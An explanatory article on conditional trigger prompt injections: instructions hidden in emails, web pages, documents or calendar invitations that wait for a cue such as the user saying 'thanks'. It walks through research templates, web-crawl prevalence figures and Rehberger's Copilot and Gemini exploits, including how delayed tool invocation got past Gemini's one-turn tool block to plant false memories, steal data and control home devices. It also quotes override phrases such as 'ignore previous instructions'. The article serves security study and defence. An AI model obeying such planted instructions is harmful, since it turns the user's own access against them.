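# Conditional trigger injections: instructions hidden in web pages and documents that wait for a condition

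## What a conditional trigger injection is

A conditional trigger injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, such as a chatbot, email assistant or coding tool. The attacker writes an instruction into something the model is likely to read, such as an email, web page or shared document. The instruction tells the model to act only under a certain condition, such as when the reader is a certain person or when the user next types a certain word. The software works normally until the condition is met. The model may then carry out the attacker's instruction with whatever access the user has given it, which can include the ability to send email, move money or delete files.

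### One stream of text

A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), called the context, and repeatedly predicts the next token until it has produced a full response. It can use only the context and what training left in its weights. It has no memory of earlier messages, so the application supplies the earlier conversation again with each new one. A user message and the response to it make a turn, and a conversation made of turns is a session.

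An agent is a model that can make tool calls, which are requests to run a function outside the model, such as sending an email or opening a page. The application runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives a simple example. A user asks for today's calendar events, and the agent calls one tool that returns the date and then another that lists the events on that date, though the user mentioned neither tool.

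The default agent prompt in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) is an example of such a context. It opens by describing the model as a helpful agent, then gives the user's name and email address, the current time and a description of each tool. The user's question comes next, followed by a running log of the model's actions and the observations that the tools return. Text written by strangers enters through those observations and becomes part of the same document as everything else.

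Applications label the parts of the input, and developers train models to rank the system prompt, which holds the developer's own instructions, above less trusted text. But *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the labels as conventions and the ranking as an aim of training, since the model still processes everything as one stream. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested the labels by wrapping the same text in those of different roles. The experimenters trained probes, which read a model's internal activity, to tell which role a text appeared to have. Across four model architectures, the apparent role depended on the style of the writing, and the labels gave no reliable internal boundary. The model can therefore represent an email that reads like a user's request as something close to one.

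*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that if a system distinguishes commands from data only by looking at the text, an attacker can write text that the system has a nonzero chance of treating as a command. The argument doesn't establish how often such text works.

Engineers have solved this problem before by separating the channels. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a whistle could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new signalling system moved the control signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of computer memory, which can protect code from being overwritten and prevent data from being run. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December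 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem with one in databases, where a correctly built query ensures that nothing a visitor types will run as a command. He doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent, because they don't inherently distinguish data from instructions.

An indirect prompt injection exploits this gap by placing an outsider's instructions in content that a model reads while doing a task for its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and demonstrated the attack on several systems, including Bing's GPT-4 chat. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. With Bing's browser sidebar, instructions on a web page reached the model even when the user could not see them. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling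 the recruiter's software to approve the candidate.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) identifies three parties in a typical case: the user with a legitimate task, the agent, and the outside source the agent consults. The attacker need not be in contact with the agent when the attack runs, but an absent attacker who wants to control the timing has to write it into the text as a condition.

### The parts of the instruction

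In its plainest form an indirect prompt injection is an imperative injection, which orders the action at once. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, divide it into a payload, meaning the action the attacker wants, and an optional justification that they call a jailbreak. The justification is there to persuade the model that the action is proper, for instance by telling it that it is an auditor working for the user. A conditional injection adds a condition word ("if", "when", "once") and a trigger, which is the event or fact that satisfies the condition. They write the combination as

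EP = pattern(jailbreak, condition, trigger, payload)

EP stands for explosive prompt, which is what Szczepaniak and colleagues call a conditional trigger injection that activates in a later turn. The pattern is a sentence template that fixes the order of the parts, so one version opens with the justification and another with the condition. The formula is shorthand for combining interchangeable parts. With 32 templates, 10 condition words, 24 triggers and 104 payloads, their generator can produce 798,720 different wordings, not counting optional opening phrases. A filter that looks for known bad phrases is unlikely to work against so many variations. David C gives the same warning about prompt injection in general.

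To count as an explosive prompt, the planted text must also leave the agent's tool calls for the original request the same as they would be with a clean document. The attacker's tool calls must appear only in response to a request that contains the trigger. This formal definition is narrower than the idea behind it because the trigger has to be in the words of the user's message. A condition such as "if the user is the CEO of the company", which Szczepaniak and colleagues themselves list, does not fit it well.

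### An example in two turns

Szczepaniak and colleagues use one example throughout. A user has an assistant that can read and send mail. A stranger sends the user a message that is ordinary except for one sentence, which tells the assistant to forward all emails to an outside address when the user says "thanks". The user asks the assistant to summarize the message.

The planting happens in the first turn, when the context holds the developer's instructions, the list of tools, the user's request, the model's call to the mail-reading tool and the text of the message, including the planted sentence. The user has not said "thanks", so the condition is false, and the model writes the summary whether it treats the sentence as data or as a genuine instruction. Someone who looked only at the log of tool calls would find a call to read a message and could not tell how the model had treated the sentence.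 The summary might mention the odd sentence, giving the user a chance to notice it, or might leave it out.

The user reads the summary and types "thanks". The application sends the model the whole conversation again with that word at the end. This is the activation, because the planted sentence is still in the context and its condition now holds. If the model treats the sentence as a standing instruction, it makes the tool call that forwards the mail, and the application runs the call. The newest message in the context is harmless and really does come from the user. An imperative version of the planted sentence would have applied in the first turn, when the stranger's email was the newest text in the context.

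### Kinds of trigger

A condition can refer to anything that the model can check from its context. The main kinds differ in where the answer comes from.

| Trigger | Example of a condition | Where the model finds the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader's identity | The user is an administrator, or the application is a coding assistant | Account details in the prompt, or signs in the conversation |
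| User's words | The user says "thanks" or "yes" | The latest message |
| Task or tool | The user asks for a summary of emails, or a task calls for the email tool | The request, or the model's own next step |
| Date | A given day has passed | A clock line in the prompt, or a tool that returns the date |
| Content that appears | A text contains a number, or sensitive data enters the context | Retrieved or pasted text |

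The default agent prompt described above contains the user's name and email address and the time, so a model that reads it could check an identity or date condition immediately. If the prompt contains none of these, the model has to guess from the conversation or call a tool.

Date conditions resemble the timers in ordinary malware. *Delay Execution* (2025), an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of conventional attack techniques, describes the malware in the 3CX supply-chain attack, which picked a random date one to four weeks ahead and compared it with the computer's current time. An instruction in an email, however, can't run by itself. The model can compare dates only when something starts it, so a date condition in practice means the first time after that date that the agent works with the text in view. A user's message usually starts the agent, but MITRE's *Activation Triggers* lists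 other events that can, such as an incoming email or a newly added document.

Researchers have tested some of these kinds much more than others. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested conditions based on conversational closings ("thanks", "bye"), verbs that name an agent's tasks, and what they call meta references. They say the same mechanism allows identity, workflow and date conditions, but leave testing these to later work. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, tested conditions based on a tool call, a time, an emotion, a place or keyword, and a combination of cues. Their example of a time cue is a user mentioning a 5 pm cutoff, so the trigger depends on the user's words rather than a clock.

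Triggers also differ in how long after the model reads the hidden instruction they activate. A condition on the user's identity can activate in the same turn, as soon as the model reads the page. Such a condition lets the attacker choose which users to target but doesn't delay the attack. The "thanks" example spans two turns of one session. To reach a later session, the text has to enter persistent state, meaning what an agent keeps after a request is finished, such as stored memories or reusable skill files. Li and colleagues use the term Sleeper Attack for content that an attacker plants in one interaction and activates in another. They count conversation history as persistent state too, so a Sleeper Attack can also happen inside a single session. In their example, a web page contains a hidden instruction to email the user's payment-app balance to the attacker the next time a task calls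 for the email tool.

These delays are easy to confuse with the time before the model reads the text at all, since any injection can sit unread in a mailbox. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* notes that such text can persist for a long time and reach several users and tools in one organisation. The terms in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, don't follow this distinction. *Triggered* covers any injection that a user's action or another event sets off, which would include an imperative injection that acts when somebody opens the document. *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions* is closer to a conditional trigger injection, since it describes instructions that refer to a future event such as a keyword or the next interaction.

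### Backdoors and adversarial triggers

A backdoor is a rule that someone has trained into a model's weights, so that the model behaves normally until a certain cue appears. *BadNets* (2017) and *Sleeper Agents* (2024) are well-known demonstrations. A Sleeper Attack, despite its name, involves no training. Szczepaniak and colleagues describe the explosive prompt as a backdoor that requires no access to training, and the two do behave alike, since both have a dormant rule and a cue that the attacker chooses.

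A conditional injection differs from a trained backdoor in the access an attacker needs and in where the rule is stored. A trained backdoor requires control over the training data or the weights. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an indirect injection takes less technical skill, less money and almost no control over the model. A backdoor in the weights is present wherever that copy of the model is used, while an injected rule affects only the contexts that contain its text. The injected rule is also written in ordinary language, which a person or a filter can in principle read before the model does. Attacks that poison an agent's memory or document collection are an intermediate case, because they need a lasting store but don't change the weights.

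In research on attacks, "trigger" can also mean an adversarial trigger, which is a string of characters that pushes a model into behaviour it would otherwise avoid. An optimisation procedure finds the string, which often looks like gibberish and takes effect as soon as the model reads it. In a conditional injection, by contrast, the trigger is an everyday event, and the attack works only if the model understands a plain sentence and applies it correctly.

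### What the attacker gains by waiting

A condition most directly helps an attacker by letting them choose the victim. Many people may open the same public page or shared document, but a narrow condition keeps the injection inactive for nearly all of them, so fewer people can notice and report it. A reviewer who opens the document with an agent and watches its actions will also see normal behaviour unless the test happens to meet the condition. If the condition is a date, a short audit may end before that date arrives.

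Waiting can also give an injection access to a tool. Some agents refuse to call sensitive tools in a turn that has brought in untrusted text. In Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reports that Google's Gemini applied such a block only to the turn in which the text arrived. He uses the term "delayed tool invocation" for planting an instruction that makes the model call a tool in a later turn. In other cases the tool is available from the start, but the data the attacker wants is not. An instruction to copy financial records achieves nothing in a session that has none, so the attacker writes the instruction to take effect when the records appear.

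Szczepaniak and colleagues add low attention to the list. They argue that people who have just typed "thanks" or "bye" are least likely to check what the assistant does next. Closings were by far the most effective triggers in their tests, but the tests involved no human subjects, so the claim about attention remains a plausible guess. Their results do support a different advantage, unrelated to timing or targets. Models that refused an order sometimes carried out the same order in conditional form (16.5% of cases on average, against 2.4%), so an attacker might add a condition just to get past the refusal.

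The drawback for the attacker is that they cannot be sure the trigger will occur. In the threat model that Szczepaniak and colleagues set out, the attacker cannot see the system prompt or the user's messages and cannot follow the conversation as it happens, so they have to guess what somebody will say or do. A user is very likely to say "thanks", but that trigger doesn't single anyone out, while a condition narrow enough to pick out one executive may never come true. The planted sentence also has to remain in the context until the condition is met, and in a long session the application may drop or condense older turns before then.

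## Instructions that depend on who is reading: Copilot and the open web

In early 2024, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, had its user's name in its context. Johann Rehberger used this to make one email produce different results for three people. Instructions hidden in public web pages mostly use a cruder condition that tests only whether the reader is a machine.

### One email, three readers

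Rehberger described the test in March 2024 in Embrace The Red's *Who Am I?*. The title refers to "whoami", a command that prints the name of the current account. Intruders often run it first after breaking into a computer. An attacker whose text reaches a model may not need such a command, because applications increasingly put the user's name and email address into the prompt. Copilot also had the user's job title and information about their manager.

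Most of the email was a biography of Albert Einstein. Rehberger added an instruction for each of three named recipients, one of them himself. Copilot was to call itself "Copirate" when greeting him, tell the second recipient that the message was not for them, and give the third a summary of the biography with one falsehood. The summary was to replace the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology with the University of Washington. He left the instructions visible to keep the test simple, though he notes that tiny type or invisible characters could have hidden them. The recipients then joined a video call and asked Copilot in Edge and Teams to analyse the email.

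Copilot picked the right instruction for all three recipients. Rehberger got his greeting, and the second recipient got "Access Denied" instead of a summary. The third got a long preamble explaining the task, then a summary that placed the University of Washington in Zurich. A careful reader might have been suspicious of the preamble, but Rehberger says an attacker could make the output more concise.

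All three received the same text, but their contexts contained different user names, and the model had to match the name against three rules. The injection was therefore planted and activated in the same turn.

The test shows that Copilot could apply such a condition, but not how often it would. Rehberger reports one result per recipient, the recipients were friends who knew about the experiment, and nobody outside the list of three opened the email as a comparison. He also warns that models usually, but not always, follow instructions. He reports no tests of the other conditions he suggests (a request for a summary, a request for a translation, a manager's job title).

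Rehberger reported the issue to Microsoft, which responded that it did not require immediate servicing. He more or less agreed, because he knew of no reliable fix for prompt injection. He thought the main protection was the notice under Copilot's answers that AI-generated content may be incorrect, but he suspected that most users would not realize this could mean an attacker was controlling the answer.

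An email's sender has already chosen its recipients, so a condition on the reader's name adds little unless the message goes to a long list or somebody forwards it. The condition is more useful in a shared document, or when the payload does more than change a summary. Rehberger's later exploit, in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, started with an email or shared document that made Copilot read the user's other messages without asking. Copilot then put the stolen data into invisible characters inside a link to the attacker's site. He lists an identity condition as an optional part that would limit the theft to one person.

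### "If you are an LLM"

Whoever writes a public page doesn't usually know who will open it, so the simplest identity condition on live pages is "if you are an LLM" or a variant. This excludes human readers but applies to every language model, regardless of who is using it, so it amounts to an order to act at once for any model that reads the page.

The condition distinguishes software from people only if people can also see the text. Some sites put a visible instruction in a sign-up or application form for an AI to include a certain word in its answer. People should leave the word out, so the answer shows whether a person or software filled in the form. If the same instruction is hidden from people, the condition excludes almost nobody. The author may just be using the condition to address the AI, or hoping that it makes the instruction look legitimate.

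Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the best available count of such text in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), using about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, including "ignore previous instructions" and many variants made by swapping in synonyms, and found 27,860 matches.

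Many of the matches were harmless, because tutorials, source code and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted them, often labelling similar matches as a group, and kept 12,075 that worked as instructions to a machine. They accepted matches in HTTP headers (the lines a server sends before the page itself) without this check, reasoning that such phrases would not ordinarily appear there.

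The 12,075 injections were on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages, or about one page in 124,000. They were on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000. Both rates are lower bounds, since the search could miss injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording. With so few real cases, a detector's false alarms could easily outnumber its correct detections.

An agent doesn't choose pages at random, so its chance of meeting an injection on a given visit differs from one in 124,000. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains and most common on those ranked between 100,000 and a million. Some topics, including job listings and shopping, had higher rates even on some more popular sites.

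A few site owners also have a large effect on the page count. In the larger collection described below, one template asking for a story about some topic appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. The typical injection is a site owner's message to visiting software. Within Common Crawl, site operators supplied 80.6% of the injections, while people posting comments or other messages supplied 1.8%.

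### What the injections ask for

To study the wording, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. They found these by searching specifically for injections, so the additions don't belong in the prevalence figure. The combined collection has 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Conditional phrasing such as "if you are an AI" appears in 1,228 injections (8%), on 985 pages. Even if all 985 pages had come from Common Crawl, that would be only about one page in 1.2 million.

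The table gives the aims that the reviewers assigned. An injection can have several aims, so the rows overlap.

| Aim | What the text asks for | Injections | With conditional phrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disruption | Random numbers, endless repetition, destructive commands | 8,894 | 739 |
| Data protection | Not to train on or reuse the content | 4,093 | 987 |
| Bot identification | A marker word in the answer, or a visit to a monitored address | 3,096 | 189 |
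| Unclear | Dropping the current task for another | 2,632 | 471 |
| Reputation | Praise, citations or a recommendation | 1,521 | 40 |
| Data theft | The system prompt or secret keys | 13 | 1 |

Conditional phrasing is most common in the data-protection row, at 24%, and 940 of those 987 injections concern copyright. It is rare among attempts to gain praise and appears in only one attempted theft. On this evidence, "if you are an AI" is mainly a phrase site owners use to warn off scrapers.

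About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Most of these were in places that a browser never displays, such as headers, comments and metadata. The X-AI header alone contained 6,535 of them. Others were in the page's text but hidden, most often with a colour close to the background. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages again in January 2026, they could see only 236 injections on screen.

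They also looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had an injection then, as did 93.1% of those with a copy from three months earlier. Many injections therefore last a long time, but by January 2026 about a third of those written into the body of a page had gone, perhaps because a job advert had closed or a form had changed.

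### How often the injections worked

Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 distinct injections at random and asked 13 models to summarize the page that contained each one. Every model received every page in four formats: plain text, HTML, the raw server response, and a snapshot of the page rendered in a browser. People inspected the outputs of all 5,200 runs and found that the model had followed the injection in 81 of them, or 1.6%.

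Models followed the injection in 3.9% of plain-text runs, 1.1% of HTML and snapshot runs, and 0.2% of raw-response runs. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that markup contains clues that a passage is hidden, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence. But HTML and raw responses were also too long for some models. About a quarter of the raw-response runs ended in an error, and these counted as runs in which the model didn't follow the injection. Leaving out all 654 failed runs raises the overall rate only to 1.8%.

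Small models, with up to eight billion parameters, were the most susceptible, at 4.2% overall and 8% on plain text. The two closed models, one of them GPT-5.4, followed the injection in 5 of their 800 runs and pointed it out in 201. In six runs across all the models, the model pointed out the injection but complied anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates describe the injections people happened to write, many of which are jokes, such as an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. A determined attacker would presumably test several versions and keep the best. The plain-text rate may also understate the danger of injections that the model sees, because extracting a page's text leaves out its headers and any injections in them.

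The breakdown is by model size and page format, so it doesn't show whether "if you are an AI" makes an injection more effective. A single request for a summary also couldn't show whether the text would affect a later action, which Khodayari and colleagues list as a limitation.

### What companies have reported

Google also searched Common Crawl for phrases such as "if you are an AI". The researchers used Gemini to check whether each passage was out of place in its document, then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and many pages with instructions for AI systems not to crawl them. One page was designed to lure agents to a second page that never finished loading.

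The same team repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no page count, so the increase could be only a few pages. The malicious examples tried to steal data or delete files, and most looked like experiments by individual site owners. The team saw no significant number of advanced attacks, such as copies of the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025.

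Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, described ten cases the same week in April 2026 in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. They include a command to delete files, a hidden request to credit a blogger and recommend his consulting, and a page with full instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani labels two as conditional targeting of AI. As he describes them, both would apply as soon as a model read the page.

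One of those two begins "If you are an AI assistant", asks for a secret API key, and tells the model not to reveal "the flag". Sewani classes it as credential theft. But in hacking contests, "flag" is the usual word for the hidden answer, so whoever wrote the instruction may have been trying to stop AI systems from solving a puzzle.

The word "trigger" can mislead here too. Sewani uses "trigger patterns" for the phrases that set off Forcepoint's detection system, including "ignore previous instructions", which states no condition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* instead describes these phrases as common triggers for the attack itself.

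*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes the most elaborate page, an advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and fabricated comments. Its code contained 24 hidden attempts to make any AI system reviewing the advertisement approve it, each labeled with the injection technique it used. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in actual use.

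Unit 42 and Khodayari and colleagues used different samples, so their figures don't necessarily conflict. Khodayari and colleagues found that 87% of injections were hidden, but headers account for about half of their collection. Unit 42 worked from its own telemetry and counted delivery methods, of which visible text was the most common at 37.8%. The companies' cases can't simply be added together either, because the $5,000 PayPal page is in both Unit 42's list and Sewani's.

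*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns, reported by the security company Zscaler, that could fool models in tests. Both sets of attackers first manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their sites. One site posed as the documentation of a Python library and told agents working on code that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler ran its own agent on the site with 26 different models, and four made the payment.

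The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative source. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated it legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model did when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Zscaler ran the tests in its own sandbox, so Mascellino reports no evidence of how many agents in ordinary use lost money.

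### Payloads that act at once and payloads that wait

Most of these payloads have no condition, or one that is already true when a model reads the page. A few depend on a more specific condition.

| Payload | Condition | When it can act | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of a fraudulent advertisement | None | At once | Unit 42 |
| "If you are an AI" notices | The reader is a model | At once | Khodayari and colleagues |
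| Purchase of a $3 licence key | The agent is working on code | At once, if it has such a task | Mascellino |
| A confession in a job application | The agent is writing from the advert | At once, or in a later turn | Khodayari and colleagues |
| "Remember this company" buttons | The user later asks about a related subject | In later conversations, through memory | Microsoft |

The job advert tells any AI assistant that uses it to write a summary and an application to begin by admitting that it is a bot, or to use a stock phrase. If an applicant asks for the application straight away, the condition is met in the same turn that the model reads the advert. If the applicant discusses the job first, the instruction has to stay in the context until they ask for the application. The advert's author was trying to catch automated applicants and probably didn't care when the agent wrote the text, so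 any delay is accidental.

The advertisement page uses a different kind of delay. Some of its code waits before decoding the hidden text and adding it to the page, so that a security scanner may finish before the text exists. This timer is ordinary browser code, and once the text is on the page, the model doesn't have to wait for anything.

Microsoft found a case closer to a real delay in "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens an assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. The assistant is supposed to save the instruction immediately, but the company benefits later, when the user asks for advice. This isn't strictly an indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives as part of the user's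 own prompt.

None of these studies reports a live page with a payload designed to wait for a later turn. The designs that do wait come from researchers, including Rehberger's delayed tool invocation against Gemini and the test sets of Szczepaniak and colleagues and of Li and colleagues. On this evidence, researchers have shown that delayed conditional injections are possible, but there is no documented case of a real attacker using one.

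That is only limited reassurance, because the searches were poorly suited to finding one. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to override the model's task, but they searched largely for phrases that do this. A sentence asking an assistant to forward some mail once the user says "thanks" need not contain any of those phrases. A site can also check which software is visiting and send the injection only to a particular agent. The server then applies the identity condition, and an ordinary crawler receives a clean page. Web crawlers also can't reach private messages, such as Rehberger's Einstein email, which was in three people's inboxes.

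## Google Gemini: instructions that wait for the user's next message

In November 2023, Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, could look up flights, hotels and YouTube videos through add-ons called extensions. The Workspace extension could also open the user's email and documents. Johann Rehberger found that a stranger's text could make Gemini use this extension if it told Gemini to wait until the user's next message. He called this delayed tool invocation, and over the next two years he and others used it to plant false memories in Gemini, open windows and start video calls.

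### A restriction that lasted one turn

Rehberger's write-up on Embrace The Red begins with injections meant to trigger an action immediately. Instructions hidden in untrusted content, such as an image, could make Gemini call extensions while it processed that content. In one response, Gemini called four extensions, including Flights and Hotels, but not Workspace. Rehberger concluded that Google blocked Workspace in any turn that brought untrusted content into the context.

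Security researchers call the underlying danger a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate access. Google seemed to have foreseen this danger, and Rehberger knew of no other vendor with the same restriction.

Rehberger then wrote an email instructing Gemini to print a certain sentence in its reply. That sentence was itself an instruction to use Workspace to find a document about cats and print it in full if the user submitted a new request. He asked Gemini to retrieve the email, then sent another message. Gemini called Workspace in that second turn and brought the document's text into the chat.

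Any further request from the user would satisfy the condition. An attacker who writes it this way can't choose when the instructions take effect, but only needs the user to continue the conversation. Rehberger notes that the attacker could name specific trigger words instead.

The document appeared only in the user's own chat, so the attacker gained nothing directly. If a chatbot displays images from outside addresses, an injection can leak such text by making the model write an image link to the attacker's server with the text inside the address. The user's browser then sends the text to that server when it loads the image. Google had already blocked this method in Gemini, so Rehberger considered the impact limited. He warned that it would be high if someone found another way to leak data or if Google added extensions that could write or send things.

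He reported the bypass to Google the same month. Google confirmed it was tracking the issue, but he couldn't tell how the company planned to address it. According to Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini’s long-term memory*, Google took no further steps against delayed tool invocation because there was no longer a known way to get the data out.

### Why the second turn was open

In the first turn, the restriction blocks any injected call to Workspace. At that point, the injection only needs to add a sentence to the reply, which a restriction on tools can't prevent.

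The restriction ends when the turn does, but the planted sentence stays in the conversation. The user's next request meets the condition. No untrusted content has arrived in the new turn, so Gemini can call Workspace.

The restriction was weak because it depended on when the untrusted text arrived, even though the text remained dangerous for as long as it could influence the model. Google could have kept the restriction for the rest of the conversation, but then a user who had opened one email would have had to start a new chat before asking Gemini to search their documents. Rehberger later suggested, as a compromise, that Gemini ask for confirmation before every sensitive tool call once untrusted data had entered the chat.

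Putting the condition into Gemini's reply may also have helped. By the second turn, the sentence was in Gemini's own output as well as a stranger's email, so the model may have been more likely to follow it. Rehberger didn't compare this with an email that stated the condition directly. He shows one successful run, which proves that the attack was possible but doesn't establish a success rate.

### False memories after a "yes"

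Google later gave Gemini a long-term memory, at first only for subscribers to its paid Gemini Advanced service. Gemini could save facts about a user and use them in later sessions, and the user could see them on a settings page. Rehberger subscribed for a month in the autumn of 2024 to find out whether a document could change the saved facts. He published the result on Embrace The Red in February 2025 as *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

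The restriction on sensitive tools also appeared to cover the memory tool, so Rehberger used a delay again. He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein with an instruction at the top and asked for a summary. Gemini wrote a normal summary, followed by a sentence about saving certain facts if the user typed "yes", "sure" or "no". It then offered to tell him more about Einstein.

Rehberger answered "yes". Gemini saved that he was 102 years old, liked ice cream and cookies, and believed the earth was flat. He then asked Gemini his age to check that the false entry affected its answers.

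In the 2023 test, the attacker had to wait for whatever the user said next. Here the injection also made Gemini ask a question, which made a few short replies much more likely. "No" was one of the trigger words, so declining the offer would also have met the condition. A user could avoid meeting the condition by changing the subject, closing the chat, or noticing the odd sentence above the question.

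According to Rehberger, the attack works because Gemini wrongly treats the user's trigger word as a direct request to use the memory tool. He compares the attack to phishing because it relies on persuading the user to continue the conversation, though he thinks this is probably not difficult.

The explanation is plausible, since "yes" usually means agreement to whatever came just before it. But Rehberger didn't test it against alternatives, and it doesn't fit his 2023 result, where the user only had to make an ordinary new request, which isn't consent to open a document. A simpler explanation that fits both cases is that the restriction had ended and the model followed an instruction still in its context. If mistaken consent is the real problem, Google could check whether "yes" makes sense as an answer to Gemini's last question. Google appears to have added such a check later.

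Rehberger reported the memory attack in December 2024. Google assessed it as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact, though the ticket left open the possibility of a fix. The low likelihood rating is defensible because a victim has to upload a malicious document, continue in the same chat and give one of the expected replies, but nobody measured how often people would do this.

Gemini also showed a clear notice whenever it used the memory tool, with a link to the saved information, so an attentive user could discover the false entry. But the notice appeared only once the tool was in use, and Rehberger wanted Gemini to ask for confirmation before saving anything. He also argued that such attacks, even if rare, could significantly affect an individual, because a false memory can influence many later answers.

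A false age does little harm, but a memory can also contain an instruction. Techzine describes an earlier attack in which Rehberger planted memories in ChatGPT's Mac app that made it send everything the user typed, and every answer, to an outside website. OpenAI responded by blocking that way of sending data out. Rehberger's Gemini demonstration stored only false facts.

### Fourteen scenarios from a calendar invitation

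Nassi, Cohen and Yair applied the delay to home devices and phone apps. For *Invitation Is All You Need*, published in August 2025, they put instructions in calendar invitation titles and email subject lines. They tested Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. The attack began when the user asked an ordinary question, such as what was next on their calendar, which made Gemini read the title.

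An attacker needed only the victim's email address, provided the invitation reached the calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the email. The researchers assumed most people keep the default setting and noted that some attackers, such as a spouse or colleague, would already be known senders.

Gemini's structure now made the delay more important. A central model, the orchestrator, gave tasks to specialised agents for the calendar, the home, the phone and so on, and only the orchestrator could start them. Each agent's context was private, and the orchestrator received only its output. A malicious calendar title could influence the calendar agent, but that agent could not open a window in the user's home.

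The attack got around this by making the calendar agent include the planted instruction in its output, which put the instruction in the orchestrator's context. When the user thanked Gemini, the orchestrator called the home agent, as it was allowed to do. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), Yair's later report for his security company, SafeBreach, confirms that the team used Rehberger's technique because Google's protections stopped an injection from immediately activating an unrelated agent.

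The researchers sorted the scenarios into five classes. The table shows what set off each one.

| Class | Scenario | What set it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-term context poisoning | Reading out abusive text | The request for calendar events |
| | Recommending a crowdfunding project | Every reply after Gemini read the title |
| | Sending a phishing link | Same method, not demonstrated separately |
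| Long-term memory poisoning | Saving false information | A reply such as "yes", as Rehberger had already shown |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events | A message with almost any English word |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows | "Thanks" or a similar reply |
| | Turning on a boiler | "Thanks" or a similar reply |
| | Switching lights | "Thanks" or a similar reply |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file | "Thanks" |
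| | Finding the user's location | "Thanks" |
| | Streaming the user's video through Zoom | "Thanks" or a similar reply |
| | Sending out meeting titles | A calendar question, then "thanks" |
| | Sending out email subjects | An email question, then "thanks" |
| | Spreading a worm | Same method, not demonstrated |

Eight of the demonstrations used a specific reply as a delayed trigger. These were the three home scenarios and the five working attacks that opened an app or web page.

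The first three scenarios needed no delay, because they only changed the text of Gemini's replies. In the crowdfunding test, the recommendation appeared after the user said thanks, but the injection was written to add it to every reply.

Calendar deletion is harder to classify. The same agent read the title and deleted the event, so the attack didn't have to cross from one agent to another. The injection told Gemini to wait for any English word longer than two letters, but nearly every message would contain one. In the researchers' written account, the deletion follows the request for events, while in their screenshot it comes after the user thanks Gemini. It therefore isn't clear that a delay was necessary.

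The data thefts each used two conditions. In the calendar version, one invitation told Gemini to answer calendar questions with a web address that included the names of the user's events. A second invitation told it to open that address when the user said "thanks". The request that made Gemini read the invitations could itself meet the first condition, and the user's "thanks" then made Gemini send the data. The server received the titles of six meetings. In the email version, a single subject line contained both steps, so meeting the first condition caused Gemini to write out the second.

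Of the 14 scenarios, the phishing and worm scenarios extended attacks that had worked, and the memory scenario relied on Rehberger's result, so these three were not new demonstrations. The worm would have taken contacts from stolen emails and sent those contacts the same injection.

### What the risk ratings mean

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, using a method adapted from a risk-assessment standard for cars. They scored likelihood by factors such as the expertise, equipment and preparation an attacker would need, and impact by the harm to safety, privacy, money and daily activities. They then used a table to combine the two scores into one rating.

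The researchers individually rated four scenarios critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low, so ten of the 14, or 71%, are high to critical. The published figure is 73%, which would fit 11 of 15. They may have counted the Zoom attack twice, once for a calendar invitation and once for an email. The difference is too small to affect their conclusion.

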